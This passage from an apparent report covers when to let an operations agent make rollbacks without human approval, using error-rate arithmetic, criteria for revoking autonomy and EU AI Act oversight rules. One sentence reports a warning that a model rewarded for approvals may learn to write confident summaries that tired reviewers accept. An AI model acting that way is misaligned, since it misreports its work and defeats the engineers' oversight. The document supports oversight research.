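
After 50 correct rollbacks, an agent could still get up to 6% of future ones wrong. If a wrong rollback wastes 10 hours, and approval takes 10 minutes and catches half of the mistakes, approval is worthwhile only while the error rate is above 3.3%. It takes about 90 rollbacks without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the rate is below that. Proposals that engineers rightly rejected count as mistakes, because the agent would have carried them out without approval. The estimate also assumes that future incidents resemble past ones.

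The team should judge these rollbacks by their results, not by whether engineers approved them. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, not growing trust. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, a model may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept.

A promotion applies to one action under particular conditions, and the team should withdraw it when those conditions change. A new model, a changed tool, a redesigned service or missing telemetry can make the old record irrelevant. So can an increase in rollbacks that the agent has to reverse, overrides by engineers, or incidents outside the approved kind. Zhao and colleagues propose returning the agent to shadow operation until new tests support the higher authority. No published trial has compared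 their method with a faster or slower one. Its main drawback is time, because a small company with one suitable rollback a month would need more than seven years to collect 90. Such a company should probably keep requiring approval for any action that could do serious damage and automate only minor, reversible ones.

### The EU AI Act from December 2027

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services, data centres and the domain name system.

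Most operations agents would probably fall outside this category. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The Act's introductory text gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent that rolls back an online shop's payment service performs no such function, even if its mistakes are expensive. An agent that can adjust a data centre's cooling or switch off its fire alarms is much more likely to qualify. The classification depends on the intended use, so two companies could use the same model and have different obligations.

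The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, delayed the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market or in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a member of the European Parliament who called this a loophole while the law was still under negotiation. For an agent that gets a new model every few months, coverage will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Moving the agent from read-only investigation to unsupervised repairs might qualify, but companies can't be sure yet.

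Article 14 of the AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, and stay alert to automation bias. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that a company using such a system must make sure its overseers have the necessary competence.

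Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. A company could let an agent make reversible repairs alone if trained engineers can follow what it does and stop it. An Approve button alone would not be enough. If engineers approve 97% of requests, the company would struggle to show that their oversight is effective unless it had tested how many bad requests they catch.
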